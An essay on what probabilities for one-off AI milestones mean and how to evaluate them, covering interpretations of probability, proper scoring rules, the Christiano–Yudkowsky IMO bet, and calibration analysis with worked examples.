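# Scoring forecasts of AI milestones: observed frequencies or personal credences

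## What a probability for a one-off AI milestone can mean

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often assign a probability to an AI milestone, meaning a stated achievement or measured level of AI with a deadline, such as "An AI wins gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025." Each milestone happens once or not at all, and nobody can rerun the year many times and count how often it is reached. That leaves unclear what the probability means and how anyone should evaluate it afterwards. Arguments about AI forecasts tend to treat these as a single question, though answering one does not settle the other.

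Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gave a 10% chance that some AI system would score at least 80% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by 31 December. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. If a system gets the score, she can point out that things with a 10% chance sometimes happen. If no system gets it, she had said that was more likely. Neither outcome would prove the 10% wrong, because a single outcome can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%. An outcome can still count against a forecaster by degrees (after a "yes", 10% looks worse than 60%), and the next section gives the formulas for that. But it would also help to know what would make a forecast of 10% right.

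### Three readings of "10%"

On the frequency reading, the 10% means that AI systems reach about one in ten milestones of this kind in the time allowed. A frequency is the share of comparable events in which the outcome occurred, and the events treated as comparable form the reference class. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn held that probability "is nothing but that proportion", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) recounts. The reference class is hard to choose for a one-off milestone. A class that contains only this milestone yields a frequency of 0 or 1, as a single coin toss does. A wider class could hold all mathematics benchmarks, all benchmarks less than a year old, or all scores that experts called unlikely, and each would probably give a different frequency. Richard von Mises defined probability as the limit of a frequency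 in an endless series of trials, and accordingly said that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. By the same definition, the probability of a single benchmark score has no meaning either.

On the chance reading, the 10% measures how strongly the laboratories, the hardware and the problems together tend to produce the score, whatever anyone believes. Karl Popper proposed such tendencies, or propensities, to make sense of statements about single radium atoms, though in his early version they belong to a repeatable experiment and show up in its long-run frequencies. Ronald Giere allowed propensities in single cases without reference to frequencies, and an AI milestone needs his version because the year 2026 is not a repeatable experiment. But nobody can observe a propensity of this kind. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* illustrates this with the 2016 US presidential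 election. If a prediction market puts Hillary Clinton at 60% one day and 80% a week later, her real chance has probably not changed that fast, so the market price gives poor information about it. Similarly, when a market on an AI benchmark jumps because a company announces a new model, the real chance may not have jumped that day, since the company may have finished the model weeks earlier.

On the credence reading, the 10% is how confident this forecaster is that the score will be reached. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, as a number from 0 to 1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied it to betting from the 1920s on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, de Finetti's definition is roughly that your credence in an event is $p$ if $p$ is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Our forecaster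 would pay 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the score is reached, and would just as willingly sell it for 10 cents, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 against. A colleague who would pay 40 cents does not contradict her, because each of them is stating only their own confidence.

Someone whose credences are inconsistent can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose the forecaster would pay 12 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the best score lands between 80% and 90%, and 4 cents for one that pays a dollar at 90% or above, but would sell a ticket that pays in either case for 14 cents. A trader could sell her the two separate tickets for 16 cents and buy the combined one for 14. The payouts would cancel, leaving her with a loss of 2 cents. Ramsey and de Finetti concluded that rational credences must obey the laws of probability, which here means pricing the combined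 ticket at 16 cents. This constraint is weak, since a person can satisfy it and still be 99.9% sure of something unreasonable.

Actual bets are also an imperfect measure of belief. People may refuse to bet, or buy only below the price at which they would sell. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. His bet may reveal little about his credence, since he could not have spent the winnings. Later writers therefore define a credence by the price a person regards as fair, whether or not she bets.

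A forecaster can accept more than one of these readings. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, which connects chance and credence, someone who knows that the chance of an event is $x$, and has no better information about the outcome, should have credence $x$ in it, or $C(A \mid ch(A)=x)=x$. Philosophers also use "probability" for the degree to which the evidence supports a claim. A forecaster who means that by "10%" presumably also has a credence of 10%, so the distinction makes little difference to scoring her forecast. A later section takes up the dispute over whether any of these readings fits an event without precedent.

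### From a remark to a question with an answer

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) compares such statements with the method of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who began testing expert predictions systematically. Tetlock ties a forecast to an objective measure, sets a deadline and waits. Waiting does not help with forecasts of human extinction. Tetlock is now involved in a project that has AI systems forecast a range of AI-caused disasters, starting from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The range includes smaller disasters partly because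 people can observe them.

A forecast can be scored when its wording and deadline are precise enough for a resolution, the ruling on whether the question came out yes or no. Detailed rules can change the resolution. For example, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question on a play-money prediction market, resolves to the highest accuracy reported as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI releases an updated problem set of comparable difficulty, the updated set counts. An AI system qualifies only if it runs within realistic deployment constraints and has no unfair advantage over the human baseline. If only the original problems counted, the same performance might lead to the opposite ruling.

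The measure that defines a milestone can stop being usable before the forecast's deadline. The evaluation group METR publishes a "time horizon" for AI models, the length of task (in the time a skilled human needs) that a model completes half the time. A comment under Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026* links to an informal poll of METR staff about the end of 2026. On average, they gave 68% to a horizon beyond 16 hours (12 respondents) and 29% to one beyond 32 hours (10 respondents). The poll was sensibly conditional on METR still reporting something like the present metric. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so a question about 32 hours could easily end without a usable answer.

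Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is even harder to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, lists eight definitions in use. It reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between descriptions that sound similar. Forecasting platforms have to replace the broad idea with verifiable criteria, which are usually easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues think this likely makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys.

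Another option is to have a panel decide whether the milestone has been reached. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked whether, before 2100, more than half of the institute's own panel would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A vote will produce an answer where a direct test might not, but respondents are then forecasting what the panelists will believe, and the panelists could recognise AGI late or declare it too early.

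### Probabilities, distributions and dates

The simplest kind of forecast is a probability for a yes/no question. For example, the median expert in that survey gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree before 2100.

Where the milestone is a level on some scale, a forecaster can give a probability distribution over the whole scale. At one point the traders on Manifold's FrontierMath question had spread their probability like this:

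| Best Tier 4 score by the end of 2026 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| below 30% | 1% |
| 30–40% | 3% |
| 40–50% | 8% |
| 50–60% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% |

This gives a yes/no forecast for every boundary in the table. For instance, the probability of a score of 80% or more is 16%. The median (the score with even odds on either side) is about 68% if one spreads the probability evenly within each band. This also keeps information that a single threshold loses. Results of 79% and 35% both count as "no" on the 80% question, although the traders had thought one far more likely than the other.

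A median date is easy to misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median means that AGI is as likely to arrive before 2050 as after it, so an arrival in 2041 would not refute the forecast. These dates are also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI has arrived, which had a median probability of 80%. A forecaster who held both median answers would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and AGI by 2065 a probability of 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Her even-odds year would therefore fall between 2050 and 2065, later than the 2050 that a headline would report.

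Well-built date questions let forecasters assign probability to "much later or never". Metaculus' *Reliable 8h time horizon by Gemini 2.5 Pro scale model* (2025) has the usual form, with a median of July 2029, quartiles of December 2028 and March 2030, and a separate 0.1% for anything after June 2040. Only one person had answered it, so it is useful only as an example of the format.

Some percentages in forecasting reports may not be probabilities of the event. The institute asked its panelists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best match to reality. It then reported the answers as probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, objected to this. The objection looks right, because someone can be certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and also that those panelists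 will be wrong.

### Who makes the forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers are the oldest source of these numbers. The respondents know the technology, but they have no track record on AGI specifically, and their answers vary a great deal with the wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Superforecasters are generalists selected for a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term originally referred to the most accurate two percent of participants in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

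Anyone can forecast on open platforms. Metaculus collects probabilities and scores them, while Manifold has its users trade. Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, using criteria less demanding than many definitions of AGI.

Scenario writers also make forecasts, usually from an explicit model. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a related milestone, an AI that the leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. Both milestones describe conditions inside a company, so outsiders may find it hard to confirm on the day that they have been reached.

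AI systems have recently begun making forecasts too. Two of them took the top places in the Metaculus Cup in early September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

### Meaning and evaluation come apart

People who think probabilities are credences can test them by counting outcomes, as people who think they are frequencies do, and not only by scoring one forecaster on one event. Ramsey defined probability as degree of belief, then asked which degree of belief would be best for a man who takes any yellow toadstool to be unwholesome. He answered that it would, in general, be the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome.

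The same approach works for AI milestones. Suppose our forecaster gives 10% to each of fifty unrelated milestones over several years, and means each number only as a statement of her own confidence. If about five come true, her confidence was about right for questions of this sort, but if twenty do, she has good reason to revise how she forms it. We can test her forecasting this way without her ever claiming that any one milestone had a frequency of 10%. Someone still has to choose a reference class by deciding which forecasts to count together, but that choice is part of evaluating the forecasts and doesn't change what each probability means.

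Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues this way. It defends probabilities for events that will never repeat, such as a landing on Mars before 2050, and one of its main supports is a frequency. The essay says that when the forecasting team Samotsvety gives things a 17% chance, they happen about 17% of the time, though it presents no tally for that figure. Such agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes is called calibration, which a later section covers.

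A frequentist can also accept a probability for a single proposition. In the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, the speaker who defends frequentism holds that a proposition is simply true or false, and that the thing to study is how well a method performs. If a method outputs a "Bayesian probability" for one proposition, he treats the number as an estimate of whether the proposition is true and is content to judge it by its Brier loss, the squared difference between the number and the outcome.

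## How one outcome scores a stated credence

The Brier score applies even to a single forecast, because it depends only on a probability and an outcome. If a forecaster reports a probability $q$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, her score is $(q-y)^2$. The forecaster who gave a 10% probability that an AI would score 80% on FrontierMath Tier 4 gets $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$ if one does and 0.01 if none does. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

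The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so it is $-\ln q$ after a yes and $-\ln(1-q)$ after a no. Her 10% gives a penalty of 2.30 after a yes or 0.11 after a no. The penalty has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

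### Why she should report what she believes

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects her best score when she reports her actual credence. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose her credence is $p$ and she reports $q$. By her own lights she will lose $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$, so her expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \;=\; p - 2pq + q^2 \;=\; p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

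She controls only the second term, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. If her credence is 10%, she expects to lose 0.09 by reporting 10% and 0.10 by reporting 0% or 20%. For the logarithmic score, the expected loss is $-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and setting its derivative to zero again gives $q = p$.

The $p$ in these formulas is the forecaster's own credence. The derivation doesn't use how often similar milestones come true, so someone who thinks a one-off milestone has no frequency can still accept the score. Waghmare and Ziegel's general definition also uses the forecaster's belief about the outcome's distribution. A rule is proper if, under that belief, no other report has a lower expected penalty than the believed distribution itself. A frequentist can use the same algebra with $p$ as a long-run frequency, and the best constant report is then that frequency.

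Some natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the plain distance $|q-y|$, the expected loss would be $p + q(1-2p)$. When $p$ is below 50%, this is lowest at $q = 0$, so a forecaster who believes 10% should report 0%. Counting how often forecasts land on the right side of 50% also fails, because it scores 51% and 99% the same. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that several papers on AI forecasters report this kind of accuracy.

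Proper scores encourage careful assessments as well as honest ones, as Gneiting and Raftery (2004) say in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Suppose our forecaster could find out whether a laboratory has a stronger mathematics model on the way. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the answer would raise her credence to 50% and a four-in-five chance that it would lower it to practically zero. Finding out would reduce her expected Brier score from 0.09 to $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the negative Brier score as a reward for training a language model to forecast. They formally divide the model's expected shortfall into an information gap (it failed to find available evidence) and a reporting gap (it stated a different probability from the one its evidence supported). A bad score on one event could come from either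 gap or from bad luck.

### The Christiano–Yudkowsky forecasts

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how AI progress would go, gave different probabilities that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. Christiano (2022) wrote down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI made before the contest had to be capable of winning gold in one of the years 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and similar conditions of an existing proposal called the IMO Grand Challenge. Christiano's probability was below 8% and Yudkowsky's was above 16%. They bet what Christiano called "1 bit of epistemic credit" rather than money.

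The wording did not settle when the AI had to exist. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and he disliked the Grand Challenge's demand that the AI be open-source before the contest. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet on an AI built before the IMO, because he had been predicting that. Scoring also requires exact probabilities, and "below 8%" and "above 16%" are only bounds. Christiano later said he would treat Yudkowsky's forecast as a flat 16%. If Yudkowsky hoped for more credit after a yes, Christiano had wanted him to name a higher figure in advance, because Christiano would then get more credit after a no.

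In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems within the time limit. IMO coordinators graded the solutions by the criteria they use for students and gave them 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score (Luong and Lockhart 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The IMO checked only the answers, not the system that produced them. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model, though a commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* noted that the company had not worked with the IMO on the test. The Manifold market was to resolve yes if either man acknowledged success, and it did after Christiano confirmed the result.

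Taking the forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%, the scores are as follows.

| Forecast | Brier, gold | Brier, no gold | Logarithmic, gold | Logarithmic, no gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano, 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 | 2.53 | 0.08 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 | 1.83 | 0.17 |

Yudkowsky did better on both scores. He had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so their logarithmic scores differ by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. This ratio of 2 is the likelihood ratio, the "1 bit" of the bet. Someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. A failure would have favoured Christiano's by 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one, which Christiano calculated as an eighth of a bit.

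The result does not show that 16% was the right number. If we hold Yudkowsky to that figure, he too thought gold would probably not happen. Because it did happen, any higher forecast would have scored better. One commenter on Christiano's post had said 30%, which earns a Brier score of 0.49, and someone who had said 100% for no reason would have scored a perfect 0. The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score, before the outcome is known, from reporting their actual credence. At a credence of 8%, Christiano could expect a score of 0.074 from reporting 8% and 0.080 from reporting 16%. At 16%, Yudkowsky could expect 0.141 and 0.134, so each man could sincerely expect his own forecast to score better.

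It's also unclear how far the factor of 2 should carry over to the two men's wider views about AI. Christiano had at first written that a reader who gave both of them equal weight should afterwards give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him. A commenter thought a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable, and Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. Each of them had thought about the question for a few hours at most, and Christiano described his own forecast as mostly an intuition about a field he had never worked in. A small update also seems right to me arithmetically, because if either number could easily have come from the other man's general picture of AI, the outcome is only weak evidence about which picture is better.

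The mix of problems also mattered. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five solved problems were just enough for gold, and that the 2025 exam had five easy or medium problems and one extremely hard one, instead of the usual two hard ones. On an ordinary exam, the same systems might have missed gold. Christiano had allowed for this by reasoning that one of four exams would probably suit a machine, which was part of why he gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold but less than 4% of solving the hardest problem. By his rule, the hardest problem of 2025 was the sixth, and no AI system earned even partial credit on it.

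### Scoring quantities and dates

A forecast of a benchmark score or an arrival date is a whole distribution, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to it. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the forecaster gives to a value of $x$ or less, and let $y$ be the value that occurs. Then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 \, dx,$$

where the term $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if the value turned out to be $x$ or less and 0 otherwise. Each $x$ thus poses a yes/no question, such as "Will the milestone arrive by 2030?", and the integral adds up the Brier scores for all of them.

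For simplicity, this example uses only the seven boundaries between the bands of the Manifold traders' distribution for the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score. Results of 79% and 35% earn the same Brier score on the 80% question, 0.026. Summed over all seven boundaries, the Brier scores are 0.44 for a result of 79% and 2.44 for a result of 35%. The second total is higher because the traders thought a score as low as 35% very unlikely.

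For a date forecast, the CRPS is measured in years. If a forecaster names a single date, her CRPS equals her error, so someone who says "the start of 2032" for a milestone reached at the start of 2029 scores 3. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2037 has the same midpoint but scores about 1.7, since she gave some probability to early arrival. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability density she gave to the actual date. If the milestone came at the start of 2038, outside her range, her logarithmic penalty would be infinite, while her CRPS would be 4.3 years.

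Many AI milestones may never arrive, but the standard definition of the CRPS covers only distributions with a finite mean. A forecaster who gives 5% to "never" has no finite mean date. Even if the milestone arrives, her $F(x)$ never rises above 0.95, so every later year adds an error of at least $0.05^2$ and her total score is infinite. The organisers of a date question can avoid this by setting a last date and scoring only the years before it.

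### Why proper scores can rank forecasters differently

Propriety determines which report is best, but not how much worse the others are. Suppose one in ten of a long series of milestones comes true, and one forecaster gives every milestone 1% while another gives each 30%.

| Forecast for every milestone | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
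| 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 30% | 0.130 | 0.441 |

The forecaster who says 10% does best on both scores, because both are proper. But the one who says 1% beats the one who says 30% on the Brier score and does worse on the logarithmic score. More data would not change this, since the table already gives the long-run averages. Waghmare and Ziegel regard such disagreement as unavoidable and conclude that evaluators should choose the score to fit the application. For AI milestones, the choice depends partly on how bad it is to call an event nearly impossible and then see it happen, so anyone who prepares for rare disasters has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

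The Brier score gives rare events little weight in another way. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly, but knows nothing special about the coin flips, averages about 0.125. Another who has no special knowledge of the rare events, but cuts the average loss on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. (Evaluators can also split an average Brier score into components, which comes up with calibration.)

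Evaluators sometimes cap the logarithmic score so that a single forecast of 0% cannot ruin a record, but Ye and colleagues note that the capped score is no longer exactly proper. Suppose the scorer treats any probability below 1% that was given to the actual outcome as 1%. A forecaster with a credence of 2% then expects to lose 0.098 if she reports it honestly and only 0.092 if she reports 0%.

### Accuracy as a reason to have credences that obey probability

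De Finetti, who defined credence by betting prices, also used a penalty in place of a bet. A person states a number for each claim, and her penalty is the squared difference between that number and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If her numbers break the laws of probability, some other set of numbers would have given her a smaller total penalty however things turned out. Leonard Savage developed proper scores more generally in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

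For example, suppose someone is 8% confident that an AI will win gold and only 80% confident that none will. Her two squared errors add up to 1.486 if an AI wins and 0.046 if none does. Had she said 14% and 86%, the totals would have been 1.479 and 0.039. The second pair has a lower total error in both cases, which she could have worked out without knowing anything about AI or mathematics.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce turned this into an argument about belief. He treats the score as a measure of how far a set of credences is from the truth, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone losing money. He argues that belief aims at accuracy, and that it is irrational to hold credences when other credences are sure to be more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) contrasts such arguments with the betting arguments of Ramsey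 and de Finetti, which appeal to practical losses. Accuracy arguments help with forecasts of extinction because a credence still has some distance from the truth even where a bet reveals little.

Joyce's argument needs a way to measure that distance, and the choice of measure needs a defence. Authors have offered several defences, and according to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, they now most often assume a strictly proper score. The usual reason is that a person with reasonable credences should not expect other credences to be more accurate than her own. If she did, she would have to change her mind without new evidence. Mathematicians have proved that, for every continuous and strictly proper score, any credences that break the laws of probability do worse in every case than some set of credences that obeys them.

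Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that this assumption only looks neutral. Someone might think that 8% and 80% can be reasonable, perhaps because the evidence about a new technology is too thin to divide the remaining 12%. She may well agree that a person with reasonable credences shouldn't expect other credences to score better. But she will apply this to her own credences as well as to those that obey the laws of probability. She therefore cannot accept a score on which 14% and 86% are sure to do better, since she would then expect to improve her score by switching. John Norton had made a related complaint, that strict propriety is biased against such a person, but he thought she had no workable way to compute an expected score. Pruss supplies one. For each level of utility, she takes her credence that the result will exceed that level, and she adds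 these credences up across the levels. When her credences obey the laws of probability, this gives the ordinary expected value.

Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments give only a little support to the laws of probability. His objection matters less for the everyday use of scores, because the derivation for the Brier score gave the "no" case a weight of $1-p$ and so already assumed a forecaster whose two credences add up to 1. Christiano and Yudkowsky both meet that condition, as does anyone who answers a platform's yes/no question with a single number and assigns the remaining probability to "no". The derivation doesn't cover forecasters who think a single number is too precise for an unprecedented event.

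Like the betting arguments, these accuracy arguments rule out inconsistent credences but not unreasonable ones. Some philosophers hope to use accuracy to derive a duty to follow the evidence as well, but Meacham raises several difficulties for this.

### When an honest report is not the best one

The case for honest reporting assumes that the resolution is correct, that the forecaster receives her score, and that she wants only a good score. Each assumption can fail for AI milestones.

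Suppose a share $\eta$ of rulings is wrong, with errors equally likely in both directions. A question can then come out "yes" because the event happened and the ruling was right, or because it did not happen and the ruling was wrong. The probability of a recorded yes is

$$p(1-\eta) + (1-p)\eta \;=\; \eta + (1-2\eta)p.$$

A proper score rewards the forecaster for predicting the recorded ruling on whether an event happened. If 5% of rulings are wrong and her credence in the event is 5%, her best report is $0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.05$, or 9.5%. Half of that is the chance that the event doesn't happen but is ruled to have happened. If her credence in a second event is 0.1%, her best report is about 5.1%, so readers could hardly tell that she thinks it fifty times less likely than the first.

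An error rate of 5% is high but not absurd. Paleka and colleagues cite a rate of 1–5% for one method that resolves questions automatically with an AI search tool, and they mention repeated mistaken or disputed rulings on the real-money platform Polymarket. With a 1% error rate, the best report for a credence of 5% is 5.9%. Errors about AI milestones may also be more common in one direction. A company's exaggerated announcement could cause a false yes, and a capable system it keeps secret could cause a false no.

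Wrong rulings also make an outcome weaker evidence about forecasters. If 5% of rulings were wrong, credences of 8% and 16% would imply probabilities of 12.2% and 19.4% for a recorded yes, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.6. The chance of error is probably below 5% for the olympiad result, because the contest's own graders checked the solutions and the losing forecaster accepted the outcome.

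A forecaster may never receive her score, most obviously if the event is a catastrophe that leaves nobody to do the scoring. More often she receives it but has another aim, such as alarming the public or reassuring investors, that matters more to her than a slightly worse Brier score.

Contests create a similar problem even for people who care only about forecasting, because a prize for first place rewards the best score in the field rather than a good score on average. The winner of one 2022 contest said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues use a simple model to show why this works. A hidden fair coin determines whether a long series of other coins will land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. An honest forecaster says 50% for every flip and has an average logarithmic score of 0.69, where lower is better. A gambler who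 always says 67% averages 0.64 if heads are more likely and 0.87 if they aren't, which is worse overall. But if another gambler always says 33%, one of the two will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. In a contest about AI milestones, the pace of progress could act like the hidden coin, and the winner might be whoever had treated fast progress, or slow progress, as certain.

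## How forecasts are checked against frequencies

An evaluator needs a set of a forecaster's forecasts to check whether the things she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten. He takes the forecasts whose questions have resolved yes or no, groups them by stated probability, and computes the frequency of "yes" in each group. He then works out how far chance alone could have moved that frequency. Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts about AI milestones.

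| Stated probability | Questions | Came true | Frequency | Range to expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 15% | 1–19% |
| 30% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 10–50% |
| 70% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 50–90% |
| 90% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 77–100% |

The last column gives the range expected if the stated probability $p$ is right and the $n$ events in the row are independent. The frequency then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the range extends two standard deviations either side of $p$. Only the frequency in the 90% row falls outside its range. But in every row the frequency is closer to 50% than $p$ is, which is the usual sign of overconfidence. Events in AI are rarely independent, so realistic ranges would be wider (covered in a later section).

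A plot of frequency against stated probability is a calibration curve, and a forecaster is well calibrated if the curve follows the diagonal. Dawid points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that calibration resembles the frequency definition of probability but doesn't need repeated trials under constant conditions. The 40 questions in the 10% row could be about mathematics, robots and chip exports, sharing only the probability the forecaster gave them. Nobody has to know the "true" probability of any of them.

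The evaluator has to choose how wide to make the groups. If a forecaster says 11%, 12% and 13% once each, and each forecast gets its own group, every group will have a frequency of 0% or 100%, and even an excellent forecaster will look badly calibrated. Merging the three into one group reduces this problem but loses some detail.

### Intervals and whole distributions

For forecasts of quantities, evaluators check coverage, the share of stated intervals that contained the true value. If a forecaster gives an 80% interval for the best score on each of 20 benchmarks and 11 of the intervals contain the result, her coverage is 55%. Well-calibrated 80% intervals would usually have coverage between 62% and 98%. If five of the nine missed results were above her intervals and four were below, the intervals were too narrow. If all nine were above, she underestimated progress, and moving her intervals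 up would probably help more than widening them.

When a forecaster gives a whole distribution, the evaluator can record the percentile at which each result fell. On the Manifold traders' distribution for FrontierMath Tier 4, a result of 79% falls at about the 81st percentile, and a result of 35% falls between the 2nd and 3rd. If a forecaster is calibrated, about a tenth of the results over many questions fall in each ten-percentile range of her distributions.

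A forecaster can get good coverage without knowing much. Someone who answers "between 0% and 100%" on four benchmarks out of five, and gives an extremely narrow range on the fifth, will have coverage of about 80%. The evaluator therefore also has to look at the width of the intervals.

### Splitting the Brier score

The same problem arises with yes/no questions, and a formula from the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where it comes from. Let group $k$ contain a share $w_k$ of the forecasts, all with the stated probability $q_k$, and let $f_k$ be the frequency of "yes" in the group. By the algebra that made the Brier score proper, the average score within the group is $(q_k-f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$. Let $f$ be the frequency over all the questions. The average of $f_k(1-f_k)$ over the groups equals $f(1-f)$ minus the average of $(f_k-f)^2$, so that

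$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k-f)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}.$$

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the frequencies. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separated events that happened from events that did not, regardless of the probabilities she gave them. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the questions.

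For the 100 forecasts in the table, the Brier score splits into 0.0225 − 0.0424 + 0.2379 = 0.2180. If the forecaster had said 15%, 45%, 55% and 65% instead, her calibration error would have been zero and her Brier score 0.1955. Some of the 0.0225 calibration error is noise, because chance would have produced an average error of 0.006 on these questions even if her probabilities had been perfectly accurate.

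In *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) state the split for groups that mix nearby probabilities, where $q_k$ is the group's average forecast. This makes the split approximate. For example, if a group contains a 5% forecast that came out "no" and a 15% forecast that came out "yes", their actual average score is 0.3625, but the split gives 0.41.

Suppose three of ten milestones come true. Forecaster A gave each of the ten a 30% chance. Forecaster B gave a 60% chance to each of the three that came true and 10% to each of the other seven.

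| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.055 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.055 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don help anyone decide which milestones to prepare for. B is miscalibrated, because the events she put at 60% all happened and those she put at 10% never did, yet her Brier score is about a quarter of A's. With ten questions, her miscalibration could be luck, since three independent events that each have a 60% chance will all happen more than a fifth of the time. If the same proportions held over a thousand questions, luck could not plausibly explain her miscalibration, and she would still have the better score.

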